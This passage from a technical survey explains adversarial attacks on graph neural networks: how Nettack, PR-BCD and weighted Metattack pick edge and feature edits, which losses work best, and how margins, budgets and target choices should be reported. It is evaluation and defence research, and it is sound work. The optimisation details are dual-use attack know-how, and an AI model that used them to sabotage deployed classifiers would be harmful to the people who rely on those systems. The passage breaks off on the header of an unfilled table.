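(With 200 outcomes per cell, accuracy can change only in steps of half a point, so 85.55% is probably a misprint for 85.5%.)

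After the attack on Citeseer, the GCN has a positive mean margin even though it is wrong 57% of the time, so its correct predictions must have margins at least a third larger in absolute value, on average, than its errors. On clean Citeseer, the GCN has the higher accuracy but the Bayesian model has the higher mean margin.

The margins of the two models are not fully comparable because the researchers chose the ten highest-margin and ten lowest-margin targets separately for each model, so only 20 of the 40 targets are certain to be the same. Comparing how far each model's mean margin fell on its own targets is safer. On Cora it fell by 0.405 for the GCN and 0.229 for the Bayesian model, and on Citeseer by 0.434 and 0.172. The accuracy results also favour the Bayesian model under attack.

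All the targets were correctly classified when Zhang and colleagues selected them, but clean accuracy in the table is below 90%. They ranked the nodes by average margin over ten training runs, then trained the models five more times for the test. Some of the narrowest margins became negative in the new runs, even without edits to the graph.

### Judging a defence by how fast the margin falls

Miller, Çamurcu and colleagues (2020), in *Topological Effects on Attacks Against Vertex Classification*, evaluate a defence by how well it limits the fall in the margin. The defence changes which nodes have labels during training and leaves the classifier unchanged. It uses one of two methods: StratDegree labels the nodes with the most links in each class, and GreedyCover chooses nodes so that as many of the remaining ones as possible have labelled neighbours. They attacked 40 targets with Nettack,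 using up to 50 edits on each, and tracked the logit margin $m$ after every edit.

For low-margin targets on Cora, the median margin reached zero after about the same number of edits with all the labelling methods, so the new methods did little to delay the typical target's misclassification. But the margin fell more slowly with them. Nettack needed about 20 edits to cause the same fall that ten edits caused with randomly chosen labels. With the new methods, the classifier was therefore less confident in its errors.

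A target whose margin falls slowly can still be easier to flip if its margin starts low. For high-margin targets on Cora, random labelling produced much larger clean margins, so those targets were harder to flip even though their margins fell faster. On PubMed, the new methods also slowed the fall but started from lower margins. Miller and colleagues think the lower clean margins are probably due in part to StratDegree putting the best-connected nodes into the training set, which makes them unavailable as targets.

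They also use the margins to estimate how many edits an attacker needs. To find the budget for flipping 20% of the targets, they take the 20th percentile of the margins after each edit and record when it first reaches zero or less, interpolating between edits. Using $M$ instead of $m$ could change only the interpolated fraction. In indirect attacks on the links in Citeseer, the average budgets were:

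| Share of targets flipped | Random labels | GreedyCover | StratDegree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.5 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| 50% | 3.4 | 8.7 | 10.9 |
| 80% | 12.5 | 27.9 | 41.0 |

On Polblogs, flipping a target usually took more than 50 edits, so accuracy would have shown little difference between the methods. Miller and colleagues raised the threshold from $m = 0$ to $m = \ln 1.5$, where the true class is 1.5 times as probable as the strongest wrong class. With two classes, this means probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, or $M = 0.2$. StratDegree did much worse by this measure. Its median target reached the threshold after less than one edit, compared with about 42 for random labels. With GreedyCover, the median target did not reach the threshold within the 50 edits they tried.

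### What to report

The most informative figure is a scatter plot with one point per node, with the clean margin on the horizontal axis and the margin after the attack on the vertical axis. Nodes whose margin did not change lie on the diagonal, and nodes misclassified after the attack lie below the horizontal axis. A reader can see whether a low average margin comes from small drops across all nodes or large drops in a few.

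The change should be paired, meaning that one subtracts each node's clean margin from its own margin after the attack:

$$D(v) = M_{\text{after}}(v) - M_{\text{before}}(v)$$

The mean of the paired changes $D$ equals the difference between the two mean margins, but pairing removes the variation between nodes. Suppose an attack lowers all 40 margins by exactly 0.1, and the clean margins have a standard deviation of 0.34, as in the Cora-ML test by Wu and colleagues. Treating the before and after values as separate samples gives a standard error of $0.34\sqrt{2/40} \approx 0.076$, so the fall is only about 1.3 standard errors. The paired changes are all −0.1, so their standard error is zero. Clean margins are still worth reporting because a margin cannot go below −1, so a node that starts at 0.05 can fall by at most 1.05, while one that starts at 0.95 can fall by 1.95.

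Low quantiles of the margin describe the weakest predictions better than the mean does. With 40 targets, the lowest tenth is only four nodes, so the 10th percentile can change a lot with a different choice of targets. It also describes only the selected targets, which may not be typical of the graph.

Papers often use a ± sign for two different spreads. The spread over nodes shows how much the targets differ from one another, and the spread over random seeds shows how much the result changes when the experiment is repeated. A paper should report both and label them. Averaging the margin over seeds can also hide errors. A node with a margin of 0.5 in three runs and −0.5 in two has an average margin of 0.1, so it appears to be classified correctly even though the classifier got it wrong in 40% of the runs. For poisoning, the clean model also needs several training runs.

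Accuracy is worth reporting alongside all of these. It also helps to separate the nodes that were misclassified on the clean graph from those that became misclassified after the edits.

| Question | Number to report |
|---|---|
| How many predictions are still right? | Adversarial accuracy, which is the share of margins above zero |
| How far did the attack move a typical prediction? | Median of the paired changes |
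| How weak are the weakest predictions? | 10th percentile of the margins after the attack |
| How confident are the errors? | Median margin of the misclassified nodes only |
| How many edits does it take to flip a given share of targets? | Budget at which that quantile reaches zero |
| Would another training run give the same result? | Spread of each node's margin over seeds |

### How recent papers report the two

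Several papers from 2026 use the margin to choose edits or targets but report only how often the attack succeeded. Ngo and colleagues use it to select some of their 50 targets, then report misclassification rates with a spread over five data splits and three runs of each. In their evasion test on Cora with one edit, the GCN misclassified 32.1% of the targets under Geisler and colleagues' attack and 29.6% under Nettack. The spread printed beside each rate is 0.04 or 0.05. If these are fractions, as they appear to be, the spread is 4 or 5 percentage points, which is larger than the gap between the attacks. About 70% of the targets survived each attack, but the rates don't show how close those targets came to being misclassified.

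*A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) introduces an attack that maximises the gap between the logits of the runner-up class and the true class, but it compares attacks by success rate. With a budget of five on Cora, the new attack flips 23.0% of targets directly, and Nettack flips 19.5%. The optimisation already produces a logit gap for every target, including the 77% that did not flip, so reporting margins would have taken little extra work.

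*Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) also measures robustness differently in its theory and its results. Its theory bounds a GCN's vulnerability using the average distance between the GCN's outputs on the clean and perturbed graphs, but its table for combined edge and feature attacks reports accuracy with standard deviations.

In *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks*, Fang, Yang and colleagues (2025) report success rates and box plots of margins for 1,000 randomly chosen targets per graph, but they define the classification margin as the true class's probability after the attack minus its probability before. For one node in Cora, this was −0.32 with the most damaging single added edge they found, −0.45 with the most damaging two and −0.47 with the most damaging three, so the third edge added little. Like the paired change above, this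 margin measures how much the attack changed the output, but it leaves out the wrong classes, and its sign doesn't show whether the prediction is correct. A node whose true-class probability drops from 0.95 to 0.55 gets −0.40 and is still correctly classified, while one that drops from 0.45 to 0.30 gets only −0.15 and may now be misclassified.

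## Choosing target nodes, budgets and retraining

The margins measured after an attack depend on which nodes the researcher targets, how many edits they allow per target, and whether they retrain the model afterwards. Many papers copy their choice of targets from Zügner and colleagues' 2018 experiments.

### The 2018 protocol

Zügner and colleagues revealed the labels of a random 20% of the nodes, using half of these nodes for training and half to decide when to stop. They hid the remaining labels, which leaves 2,248 test papers on Cora-ML. They averaged their results over five random splits and initialisations, which makes the results depend less on one set of labels.

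The targets on each split were 40 test nodes that the surrogate model, trained on that split, classified correctly: the ten with the highest margin, the ten with the lowest and 20 chosen at random. Misclassified nodes were left out because an attack can't cause an error that is already there. The high-margin targets show whether an attack can overturn predictions that look safe. The low-margin targets are probably the easiest to flip, and the random ones represent the other nodes.

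The budget for each target was its degree plus two, because nodes with many links are harder to attack. A paper with one link gets three edits, and a paper with 50 links gets 52. Each edit can change a link or a word. This budget is usually more than enough. On the surrogate, an average target flipped after around three edits, while the average paper in Cora-ML has between five and six links and would get seven or eight edits. For indirect attacks, the attacker nodes were five of the target's neighbours, picked at random.

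They computed the edits on the surrogate and tested them on other models. They attacked the GCN by evasion and poisoning. For poisoning, they averaged over ten retraining runs so that one unusual run would not skew the result. Every target has its own perturbed graph, so 40 targets with ten runs each take 400 training runs per split. Finally, they recorded each target's margin.

### What the attacks did in 2018

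Direct attacks flipped almost every target in both tests. From then on, Zügner and colleagues reported only poisoning results, because they considered poisoning harder in general and a better match for transductive learning. These are the shares of targets that each model still classified correctly:

| Attack | GCN, Cora | GCN, Citeseer | GCN, Polblogs | Column network, Cora | DeepWalk, Cora |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
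| None | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Nettack, direct | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| FGSM | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Random edges | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Nettack, through neighbours | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.59 |

("Cora" here is Cora-ML. The column network is another kind of GNN, and DeepWalk uses only the links.)

The values in the top row are below 1 because the models under test differ from the surrogate, which had classified every target correctly. On Cora, the GCN misclassified 10% of the targets before any edits, so the direct attack lowered its accuracy by 89 percentage points rather than 99.

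The random attack links the target to randomly chosen nodes of other classes. On Cora, the fall it caused was about a third as large as Nettack's. On Polblogs, it did more damage than FGSM. The average Polblogs blog has about 27 links and would get a budget of 29 edits, enough to add more links to the opposing side than the blog had in total before the attack.

DeepWalk classified 63% of the Polblogs targets correctly on the clean graph but 91% after the attack through neighbours. This increase is hard to explain, and Zügner and colleagues do not comment on it.

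### Results by degree

Zügner and colleagues also split the results by the target's number of links:

| Links | 1–5 | 6–10 | 11–20 | 21–100 | 100 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, clean graph | 0.878 | 0.823 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Correct, after Nettack | 0.003 | 0.009 | 0.014 | 0.036 | 0.05 |

"Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data" concludes that high-degree nodes are slightly harder to attack. But the budget was the target's degree plus two, so a target with 100 links received 102 edits and a target with one link received three. The table shows that this budget is enough to change the predicted class of almost any node, but not how the nodes would compare if each had the same number of edits.

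Ngo and colleagues used budgets of one to five edits whatever the degree, and found a much larger difference. They averaged the misclassification rates of three attacks on four undefended GNNs, in evasion:

| Links | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified, Cora | 88% | 79% | 61% | 50% | 31% | 18% |
| Misclassified, Citeseer | 84% | 71% | 47% | 31% | 35% | 1% |

The decline is uneven. On Cora, the rate rises from 29% at nine links to 47% at twelve, but the standard deviation at twelve links is 41 percentage points, so the rise may be noise. Ngo and colleagues don't state which of their budgets these figures use. Attacks that edited words instead of links flipped 94.9% of low-degree targets and 11.9% of high-degree ones.

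Whether well-connected nodes look fragile or robust therefore depends largely on the budget rule. A later section covers why a node's degree also weakens the link between its margin and its robustness.

### How the choice of targets affects the average

Choosing targets by margin largely fixes the distribution of their margins before the attack. In a sample of 40 targets, the ten chosen for high margins typically have margins close to 1 and the ten chosen for low margins close to 0, so these 20 average about 0.5 for almost any model. Only the other 20, chosen at random, reflect the model's typical margin. If one model's typical margin is 0.1 higher than another's, its mean over all 40 targets will be only about 0.05 higher.

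The sample also overstates how common extreme margins are. Suppose the surrogate classifies 1,900 test papers correctly. The ten lowest margins belong to 0.5% of these papers but to 25% of the targets. If an attack flips all ten low-margin targets, none of the high-margin ones and eight of the 20 random ones, its success rate on the sample is 18 out of 40, or 45%. To estimate the rate for all 1,900 papers, one can apply the random targets' rate to the 1,880 papers outside the two extremes:

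$$\frac{10 + 0 + 0.4 \times 1880}{1900} \approx 40\%$$

This is almost the same as the rate for the random targets alone. Readers can make this estimate if a paper reports the three groups separately, although 20 nodes per split is a small sample.

The random group, like the others, contains only nodes that the surrogate classified correctly. Its margins therefore show how well correct predictions hold up, and multiplying the share of nodes that stay correctly classified by the model's clean accuracy gives a rough estimate of accuracy under attack on the whole test set. This estimate ignores any misclassified nodes that the edits happen to correct.

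The 2018 rule does not ensure that the sample includes well-connected nodes. *Mitigating the Structural Bias in Graph Adversarial Defenses* (2025) shows that most nodes in Cora and Citeseer have low degree, and that a GCN classifies these nodes less accurately. A random draw therefore picks mostly low-degree nodes and may miss the few with dozens of links.

Ngo and colleagues measured the effect by adding degree to the selection rule, and misclassification rates fell by 9.8 percentage points on average. For a GCN on PubMed with one edit, the average drop across six attacks was 22.6 points. They conclude that evaluations that ignore degree overstate how effective attacks are. That is true for well-connected nodes, but their sample takes a fifth of its targets from the top of the degree ranking, so it does not represent the graph either.

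Zheng, Zou and colleagues, in *Graph Robustness Benchmark* (2021), select test nodes by degree alone. They rank all nodes by degree, discard the top and bottom 5%, and divide the rest into three equal groups. From each group they draw test nodes equal to 10% of the graph, and call the three sets easy, medium and hard to attack. One of their tests added malicious nodes to a citation graph of 659,574 papers and measured the accuracy of a graph attention network, a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour:

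| Test nodes | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (low degree) | 59.9% | 42.4% | 17.5 points |
| Medium | 68.4% | 62.5% | 5.9 points |
| Hard (high degree) | 75.8% | 75.0% | 0.7 points |

A single average would hide this difference. These sets also include nodes that the model already misclassifies, so the figures describe accuracy over each whole group. The 2018 rule has the advantage of identifying nodes with narrow margins, which these figures don't do. To get both, researchers could draw random nodes from each degree group and report their clean margins.

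### What degree plus two allows

A budget of the degree plus two is enough to remove all of a node's links and add two new ones. For example, if a paper about neural networks has two links, the budget is four edits, so an attacker can remove both links and connect the paper to two papers about genetic algorithms. Only the paper's own words then suggest its original topic, and if they are ambiguous, genetic algorithms may be the better label.

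*Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* examines this problem with artificial graphs. Because the researchers know the probabilities that generated the links and features, they can calculate a node's most probable class after each edit. For a majority of nodes, the most probable class has changed in a large fraction of the graphs that the usual budgets allow.

The margin still uses the original label in those cases, so a classifier that correctly switches to the new class gets a negative margin, while one that wrongly keeps the old class gets a positive margin and appears robust. The paper calls the second behaviour over-robustness and finds it in every GNN it tests. A low margin after $d+2$ edits is therefore weaker evidence of a fault than a low margin after one edit, especially for a node with few links.

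A large budget also makes attacks harder to compare, because their success rates can all be close to 100%, as they were in the 2018 experiments. Recording the margin after each edit, as Miller and colleagues did, avoids having to choose one budget in advance.

### Retraining without an attack

Training the same GNN twice on the same graph can give different predictions. In *On the Prediction Instability of Graph Neural Networks*, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2022) trained 50 models per dataset that differed only in their random initial weights and in small variations in how graphics processors order calculations. On Citeseer, a GCN had an accuracy of 69.1% with a standard deviation of only 0.6 points, yet two runs disagreed on 7.3% of the nodes on average. Of the nodes that one run classified correctly, another run got 3.6% wrong, compared with 1.6% on PubMed.

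At the Citeseer rate, a model retrained on the unchanged graph would misclassify one or two of 40 randomly chosen nodes that the original model classified correctly. The number is likely to be higher under the 2018 rule, because a quarter of the targets are chosen for having barely positive margins in one run. Klabunde and Lemmerich also found that predictions for central nodes are more stable, so predictions will probably change more in a sample with few well-connected nodes.

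A poisoning test therefore needs a control. The researcher retrains on the clean graph as many times as on the perturbed graph, with the same splits and random seeds, and subtracts the averages:

$$\bar{D}(v) = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} M_r^{\text{perturbed}}(v) - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} M_r^{\text{clean}}(v)$$

Here $R$ is the number of runs. The clean runs should be new, because the run that selected the targets is a biased baseline. Some of the nodes with the highest margins in that run got them partly by chance, and their margins will tend to fall in the next run even without an attack. An evasion test on fixed weights does not need this control.

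### The 2026 benchmark

Ngo and colleagues repeated the evaluation on a much larger scale in May 2026. They ran 453,461 experiments on six graphs, with seven attacks (one of them a naive baseline), four undefended GNNs and nine defended models. About 78% of the experiments went into tuning the models. For a GCN, they tried 2,187 combinations of settings, such as the number of layers and the learning rate, on each split.

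They used five random splits, with 10% of the nodes for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing, and three runs per split. In each run they chose 50 test nodes that the model under attack had classified correctly:

- the ten with the highest degree
- the ten with the lowest degree
- the ten with the highest margin
- the ten with the lowest margin
- ten at random

Here the tested model's own predictions determine the targets, whereas in 2018 the surrogate's did. The tested model therefore classifies every target correctly at the start, so any error in the evasion test is due to the edits.

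The naive baseline adds or removes links using simple rules based on degree and node features, without a surrogate model. With one changed edge on Cora, the attacks caused these misclassification rates:

| Attack | GCN, evasion | GCN, poisoning | GNNGuard, evasion | GNNGuard, poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive baseline | 13.2% | 15.5% | 6.3% | 6.9% |
| FGA | 27.9% | 30.0% | 6.7% | 7.5% |
| Nettack | 29.6% | 33.5% | 6.8% | 7.5% |
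| PGD | 29.3% | 31.7% | 6.8% | 6.9% |
| PR-BCD (Geisler and colleagues) | 32.1% | 32.8% | 8.1% | 8.9% |
| SGA | 26.3% | 29.3% | 8.4% | 9.6% |
| GOttack | 28.5% | 33.3% | 8.4% | 10.3% |

Against the undefended GCN, the six more elaborate attacks flip about twice as many targets as the baseline. The differences among them are small compared with the standard deviations, which are mostly between 4 and 7 points. Against GNNGuard, the defence that prunes suspicious edges, no attack beats the baseline by more than about 3.5 points. These attacks were not adapted to GNNGuard, so an attacker who knows about the defence may succeed more often.

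With five edits, Nettack's success rate against the GCN in evasion rises to 63.7% and the baseline's to 32.1%. Nettack therefore fails on more than a third of the targets, compared with 1% in 2018. The 2018 attackers usually had more edits, could also change words, and faced fewer well-connected targets, so the difference doesn't mean that GCNs have become more robust.

The results also depend on the graph. On Squirrel, where linked nodes tend to belong to different classes, one edit by Nettack flipped only 1.9% of the GCN's targets in the evasion setting, while FGA flipped 62.4%. On the largest graph, with 169,343 papers, only three of the seven attacks finished within the 120-hour limit.

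Tuning the models raised or lowered misclassification rates by 5.2 points on average. Ngo and colleagues give the range as −16.4 to 19.1 points, but their table contains changes from −18.5 to 20.8. Tuned models were generally easier to attack on Cora and Citeseer, while on PubMed some were harder. An attack can therefore look stronger or weaker because it was tested on a model with default settings.

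Ngo and colleagues conclude that poisoning is more effective than evasion. Some of the difference may come from retraining itself, because they did not also retrain on the clean graph as a control. For Nettack against the GCN, the rate rises from 28.1% under evasion to 36.4% under poisoning on Citeseer, but only from 33.7% to 34.1% on PubMed. Klabunde and Lemmerich also found GCN predictions less stable on Citeseer than on PubMed, but the instability they measured is too small to explain the whole rise on Citeseer unless these targets are much less stable than average.

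The benchmark uses margins only to select nodes and scores attacks by misclassification rate, so it doesn't show whether the 93% of targets that GNNGuard still classified correctly under Nettack kept most of their margin. Ngo and colleagues have released their code, splits and settings, so other researchers could compute the margins. They would need to be careful with the published pseudocode, because it gives a target a score of 1 when the model still classifies it correctly, whereas the results tables count errors.

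### What a reader needs to reproduce a margin

Ngo and colleagues found that the 2018 paper gives no standard deviations and that its splits are not public. They also describe it as testing only a GCN, which is wrong, since it tested column networks and DeepWalk as well. Several later papers also leave out their splits, or don't make clear whether they tuned the model. To reproduce a reported margin, a reader needs:

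- the exact version of the graph, with its node and edge counts, and whether it includes only the largest connected part
- the training, validation and test nodes of every split
- the model's settings, how the researchers chose them, and the rule for stopping training
- the target nodes themselves, the rule that selected them, and the model whose predictions the rule used
- the type of score (probabilities or logits) and the label (true or predicted)
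- the attack's settings and surrogate, and which links or words it could change
- the budget for each target and the number of edits the attack actually made
- whether the test was evasion or poisoning, and for poisoning, the number of retraining runs on both the perturbed and the clean graph
- the random seeds and software versions
- the margin of each target in each run, before and after the attack, and how the researchers averaged them
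- the list of edits for each target and, for evasion, the trained weights, which let a reader recompute the margin without running the attack again

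## Choosing the attack that lowers the margin

A margin measured after an attack belongs to one perturbed graph out of all those the budget allows. The worst-case margin is the lowest over all of them, so the measured value is either equal to it or higher:

$$\min_{G'\in\Phi(G)} M(v; G') \;\le\; M(v; \hat{G}) \quad\text{for every } \hat{G}\in\Phi(G)$$

Here $\Phi(G)$ is the set of permitted graphs and $\hat{G}$ is the one the attack found. A low margin shows that the model is vulnerable, but a high one may only mean that the attack was weak. (Limits from the other side need certificates, which the next section covers.)

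Geisler and colleagues ran two evasion attacks against a GCN on Cora-ML, allowing each attack to edit up to half as many links as the target node has. SGA, which computes its edits on a linear surrogate and searches only a small part of the graph, flipped 51% of the targets. Their own attack, PR-BCD, works on the GCN itself and flipped 65%. Someone who ran only SGA would report that 49% of the targets withstand this many edits, when at most 35% do.

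It makes sense to run several attacks and keep the lowest margin found for each node. This includes attacks found at smaller budgets, because a graph with three edits is also allowed under a budget of five. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* applies this rule to accuracy, using the strongest attack found at or below each budget.

### Attacking one node

An attacker with a single target node wants to make that node's margin as low as possible. There are too many possible graphs to search them all, so Nettack, the attack by Zügner and colleagues, uses a simpler model and chooses one edit at a time.

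The simpler model is the linear surrogate mentioned earlier. Without a ReLU step, its two weight matrices merge into a single matrix $W$, and its logits are $\hat{A}^2 X W$. Nettack trains $W$ on the clean graph and scores each candidate edit by the negative logit margin that the surrogate would give the target $v$ after the edit:

$$s = \max_{c\neq y}\,[\hat{A}'^2 X' W]_{vc} - [\hat{A}'^2 X' W]_{vy}$$

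The attack computes this score for every edge flip and word flip the rules permit, makes the edit with the highest score, and repeats this on the new graph until it has used up the budget.

The linear surrogate makes the scores cheap to compute. Flipping an edge leaves $XW$ unchanged, so only the target's row of $\hat{A}^2$ needs updating, and Zügner and colleagues derive a formula that updates each entry in constant time. For words, adding word $i$ to paper $u$ raises the score by at least

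$$[\hat{A}^2]_{vu}\,(W_{ic} - W_{iy})$$

where $c$ is currently the strongest wrong class. Take a target with three neighbours that each have three links themselves, and suppose no two of these papers have a neighbour in common with the target. The entry of $\hat{A}^2$ is then 1/4 for the target itself and 1/8 for each neighbour. If a word's weight is 2 higher for the wrong class than for the true one, adding it to the target lowers the logit margin by at least 0.5, and adding it to a neighbour lowers it by at least 0.25.

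Nettack can miss the worst graph because the most damaging single edit may not be part of the most damaging pair. Fang and colleagues checked this for only one node in Cora, and only among links they had already shortlisted. The most damaging pair of added links contained the most damaging single link, and the most damaging three contained that pair, so a greedy search would have found the same links.

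The surrogate may also rank edits differently from the model under test. In the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, PR-BCD computed its edits on a GCN. When the model under test was also a GCN, PR-BCD beat Nettack in 10 of 15 evasion settings on the three citation graphs. On the other three undefended models, it no longer beat FGA, a simpler attack that flips the edges with the largest gradients.

*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* avoids the surrogate with a greedy brute-force attack. It tries every single edge flip at the target or one of its neighbours on the model under test, keeps the most damaging one, and repeats. For a Cora paper with four links, each edit takes about 13,500 runs of the model. This was the most effective attack on single nodes in the paper's experiments, and Nettack and PGD (described below) rarely beat it. The published version stops as soon as the model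 misclassifies the target, which is enough for measuring accuracy. Measuring how low the margin can go would require continuing the attack until the budget runs out.

### Attacking the whole graph

A global attack aims to lower accuracy, but accuracy stays constant until a prediction flips, so a gradient-based method cannot optimise it directly. The attacker therefore maximises a smoother loss, and the choice of loss determines which nodes the attack concentrates on.

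An attack that minimizes the average margin may choose edits that don't reduce accuracy. Suppose it must choose between an edit that lowers a misclassified node's margin from −0.2 to −0.9 and one that lowers another node's margin from 0.05 to −0.05. The first reduces the average margin seven times as much, but only the second reduces accuracy. The problem is worse with logit margins because they have no lower limit, so the attack can keep reducing the average by lowering the margin of a node that is already misclassified.

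Geisler and colleagues compared several losses. The table below shows the attacker's pull on a single node under five of them, at different logit margins. The pull is how fast the loss rises as the true class's logit falls, or $-\partial L/\partial z_y$, calculated here for two classes.

| Loss | Formula | $m=-3$ | $m=-1$ | $m=0.1$ | $m=1$ | $m=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | $-\ln p_y$ | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
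| Negative logit margin | $-m$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Carlini-Wagner | $\min(-m, 0)$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Masked cross-entropy | $-\ln p_y$, correct nodes only | 0 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Tanh margin | $-\tanh(m)$ | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.42 | 0.01 |

The gradient of cross-entropy is largest for the nodes that are most confidently misclassified. When Geisler and colleagues attacked PubMed using a one-layer GCN and a budget of 1% of the edges, much of the budget went to nodes that were already misclassified. In some runs, accuracy fell at first and then recovered almost to its clean value while cross-entropy kept rising.

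The Carlini-Wagner loss, which comes from work on image classifiers, ignores misclassified nodes and weights all correctly classified ones equally. An attack could therefore use its whole budget on confidently classified nodes without causing any to be misclassified.

Masked cross-entropy averages the cross-entropy over correctly classified nodes only, so its gradient is largest for nodes whose margin is just above zero. The tanh margin also concentrates on nodes with margins near zero, whether positive or negative. The probability margin behaves similarly because $M = \tanh(m/2)$ with two classes, so maximising the average of $-M$ works much better than maximising the average of $-m$. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* found that the strongest global attacks used either the tanh margin or the probability margin.

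### When attacking the narrowest margins first is optimal

Geisler and colleagues state two properties that a loss for global attacks should have:

$$\text{(I)}\quad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_y} = 0 \ \text{ when } M < 0$$

$$\text{(II)}\quad \left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_y}\right|_{M_0} < \left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_y}\right|_{M_1} \ \text{ for any } 0 < M_0 < M_1$$

Under property I, the loss gives the attack no incentive to perturb nodes that are already misclassified. Under property II, the incentive is stronger for nodes with smaller positive margins (the derivatives are negative, so a lower value means a stronger incentive). Cross-entropy violates property I, and the Carlini-Wagner loss violates property II. Masked cross-entropy has both properties when there are two classes, but only property I is guaranteed when there are more.

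They then prove that attacking nodes in the order given by such a loss makes the classifier misclassify as many nodes as the budget allows. They assume that the neighbourhoods of the attacked nodes don't overlap, so an edit aimed at one node doesn't affect another. They also assume that the number of edits needed to flip a node's prediction depends only on its margin and increases with it. A later section examines this second assumption.

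The proof works by exchange. If a plan flips one node but leaves out another with a narrower margin, swapping them takes no more edits and flips just as many nodes. For example, if four nodes need one, two, three and five edits, an attacker allowed six edits can flip the first three. Flipping the node that needs five would leave one edit, enough to flip only one other node.

The result identifies which nodes to attack but not which edges to change. In practice, an attacker must also account for overlapping neighbourhoods, especially with a large budget on a small graph such as Cora-ML.

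### Results on Cora-ML

Geisler and colleagues tested the losses on an undefended GCN with an accuracy of 82.7% on the clean graph. With 10% of the edges changed, these accuracies remained:

| Loss | Greedy gradient attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 73.6% | 72.0% |
| Negative logit margin | 69.6% | 73.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 70.9% | 75.1% |
| Masked cross-entropy | 64.1% | 73.6% |
| Tanh margin | 65.3% | 66.2% |

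In the greedy attack, masked cross-entropy lowers accuracy by 18.6 percentage points, about twice as much as cross-entropy does with the same model, budget and search method. A researcher who used only cross-entropy would therefore underestimate the damage. At a budget of 1%, masked cross-entropy lowers accuracy by 3.2 points and cross-entropy by 1.3.

The two properties don't predict the whole ranking. The negative logit margin has neither, but it does better in the greedy attack than the Carlini-Wagner loss, which has property I.

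With PGD (projected gradient descent), masked cross-entropy is slightly worse than ordinary cross-entropy. PGD gives each possible edit a probability and raises the probabilities that increase the loss. If the probabilities add up to more than the budget, it lowers them all by the same amount. Masked cross-entropy ignores a node once it is misclassified, so the edits responsible lose probability at every step until the node is classified correctly again. The node's margin can then move back and forth across zero.

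The tanh margin reduces this problem because its gradient still acts on nodes with margins just below zero and fades as they become confidently misclassified. For this reason, Geisler and colleagues relax their two properties to require that the loss level off for confidently misclassified nodes and that its gradient be strongest near zero margin, on both sides.

The best loss for an attack may be different when the edits are applied to another model. Geisler and colleagues also applied the edits computed on the GCN to models with defences. On three of these, PGD did more damage with cross-entropy than with the tanh margin, though only by 0.7 to 1.3 points. This may be because nodes with margins near zero on the GCN do not necessarily have margins near zero on the defended model.

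### Weighting nodes by their margins

Han and colleagues keep an existing loss but multiply each node's contribution by a weight that depends on its logit margin:

$$w(v) = \alpha\, e^{-\beta\, m(v)^2}$$

The attack weights nodes using separate constants for positive and negative margins. On Cora, $\beta$ is 1 for both, while $\alpha$ is 4.5 for correctly classified nodes and 1 for misclassified ones. A node's weight is therefore about 1 when its margin is just below zero, about 4.5 just above zero, 1.7 at $m = 1$ and 0.08 at $m = 2$. The attack recalculates these weights as the margins change.

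They added the weights to Metattack, a global poisoning attack by Zügner and Günnemann that computes gradients through the training process. After retraining on the changed graph, a GCN had these accuracies:

| Loss | Cora, 5% of edges | Cora, 10% | Citeseer, 5% | Citeseer, 10% | Polblogs, 5% | Polblogs, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 76.6% | 67.0% | 71.5% | 66.2% | 77.2% | 69.7% |
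| Cross-entropy, weighted | 67.0% | 56.3% | 62.6% | 53.2% | 76.6% | 69.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 72.8% | 61.9% | 64.4% | 52.2% | 83.7% | 79.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner, weighted | 69.7% | 58.5% | 60.8% | 53.3% | 83.2% | 77.0% |

The weights help cross-entropy most, lowering accuracy by a further 9 to 13 points on the citation graphs. The Carlini-Wagner loss already ignores misclassified nodes, so the weights help it less, and on Citeseer with a 10% budget they make the attack slightly weaker. On Polblogs, the improvements for cross-entropy are within the confidence intervals.

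Han and colleagues chose the constants by searching for the strongest attack, which favours their method. They also didn't compare it with the tanh margin, so the results don't show whether explicit weights improve on a loss that already concentrates on nodes with margins near zero.

An attack can instead weight each node by how many edits it provably withstands. On Cora, an attack with these weights took more than 23 hours, compared with less than two minutes for the margin weights. It also did less damage, leaving an accuracy of 68.5% at a 10% budget with cross-entropy.

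### Shortlisting edges before checking the margin

Fang and colleagues use a similar idea to choose edges for a single target. They give each candidate neighbour $x$ of the target $v$ a "noise" value:

$$\mathrm{noise}(x) = \frac{-\sum_c p_c(v)\,\ln p_c(x)}{\sqrt{\tilde{d}_x + 1}}$$

The numerator is large when the classifier predicts that the two papers belong to different classes. The denominator favours candidates with few links, because a GCN gives such neighbours more weight. Simply adding the links with the most noise changed the GCN's prediction for 74.7% of the targets on Cora.

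A second version uses noise only to make a shortlist, then repeatedly adds the link that most reduces the true class's probability on a surrogate GCN. This raised the success rate to 93.6%. A third version, NMAB, uses a longer shortlist and keeps the ten best combinations at each step instead of one, which makes it less dependent on its early choices. With as many added links as the target already had, NMAB and Nettack had these success rates:

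| Graph | GCN, Nettack | GCN, NMAB | Linear GCN, Nettack | Linear GCN, NMAB | Attention network, Nettack | Attention network, NMAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
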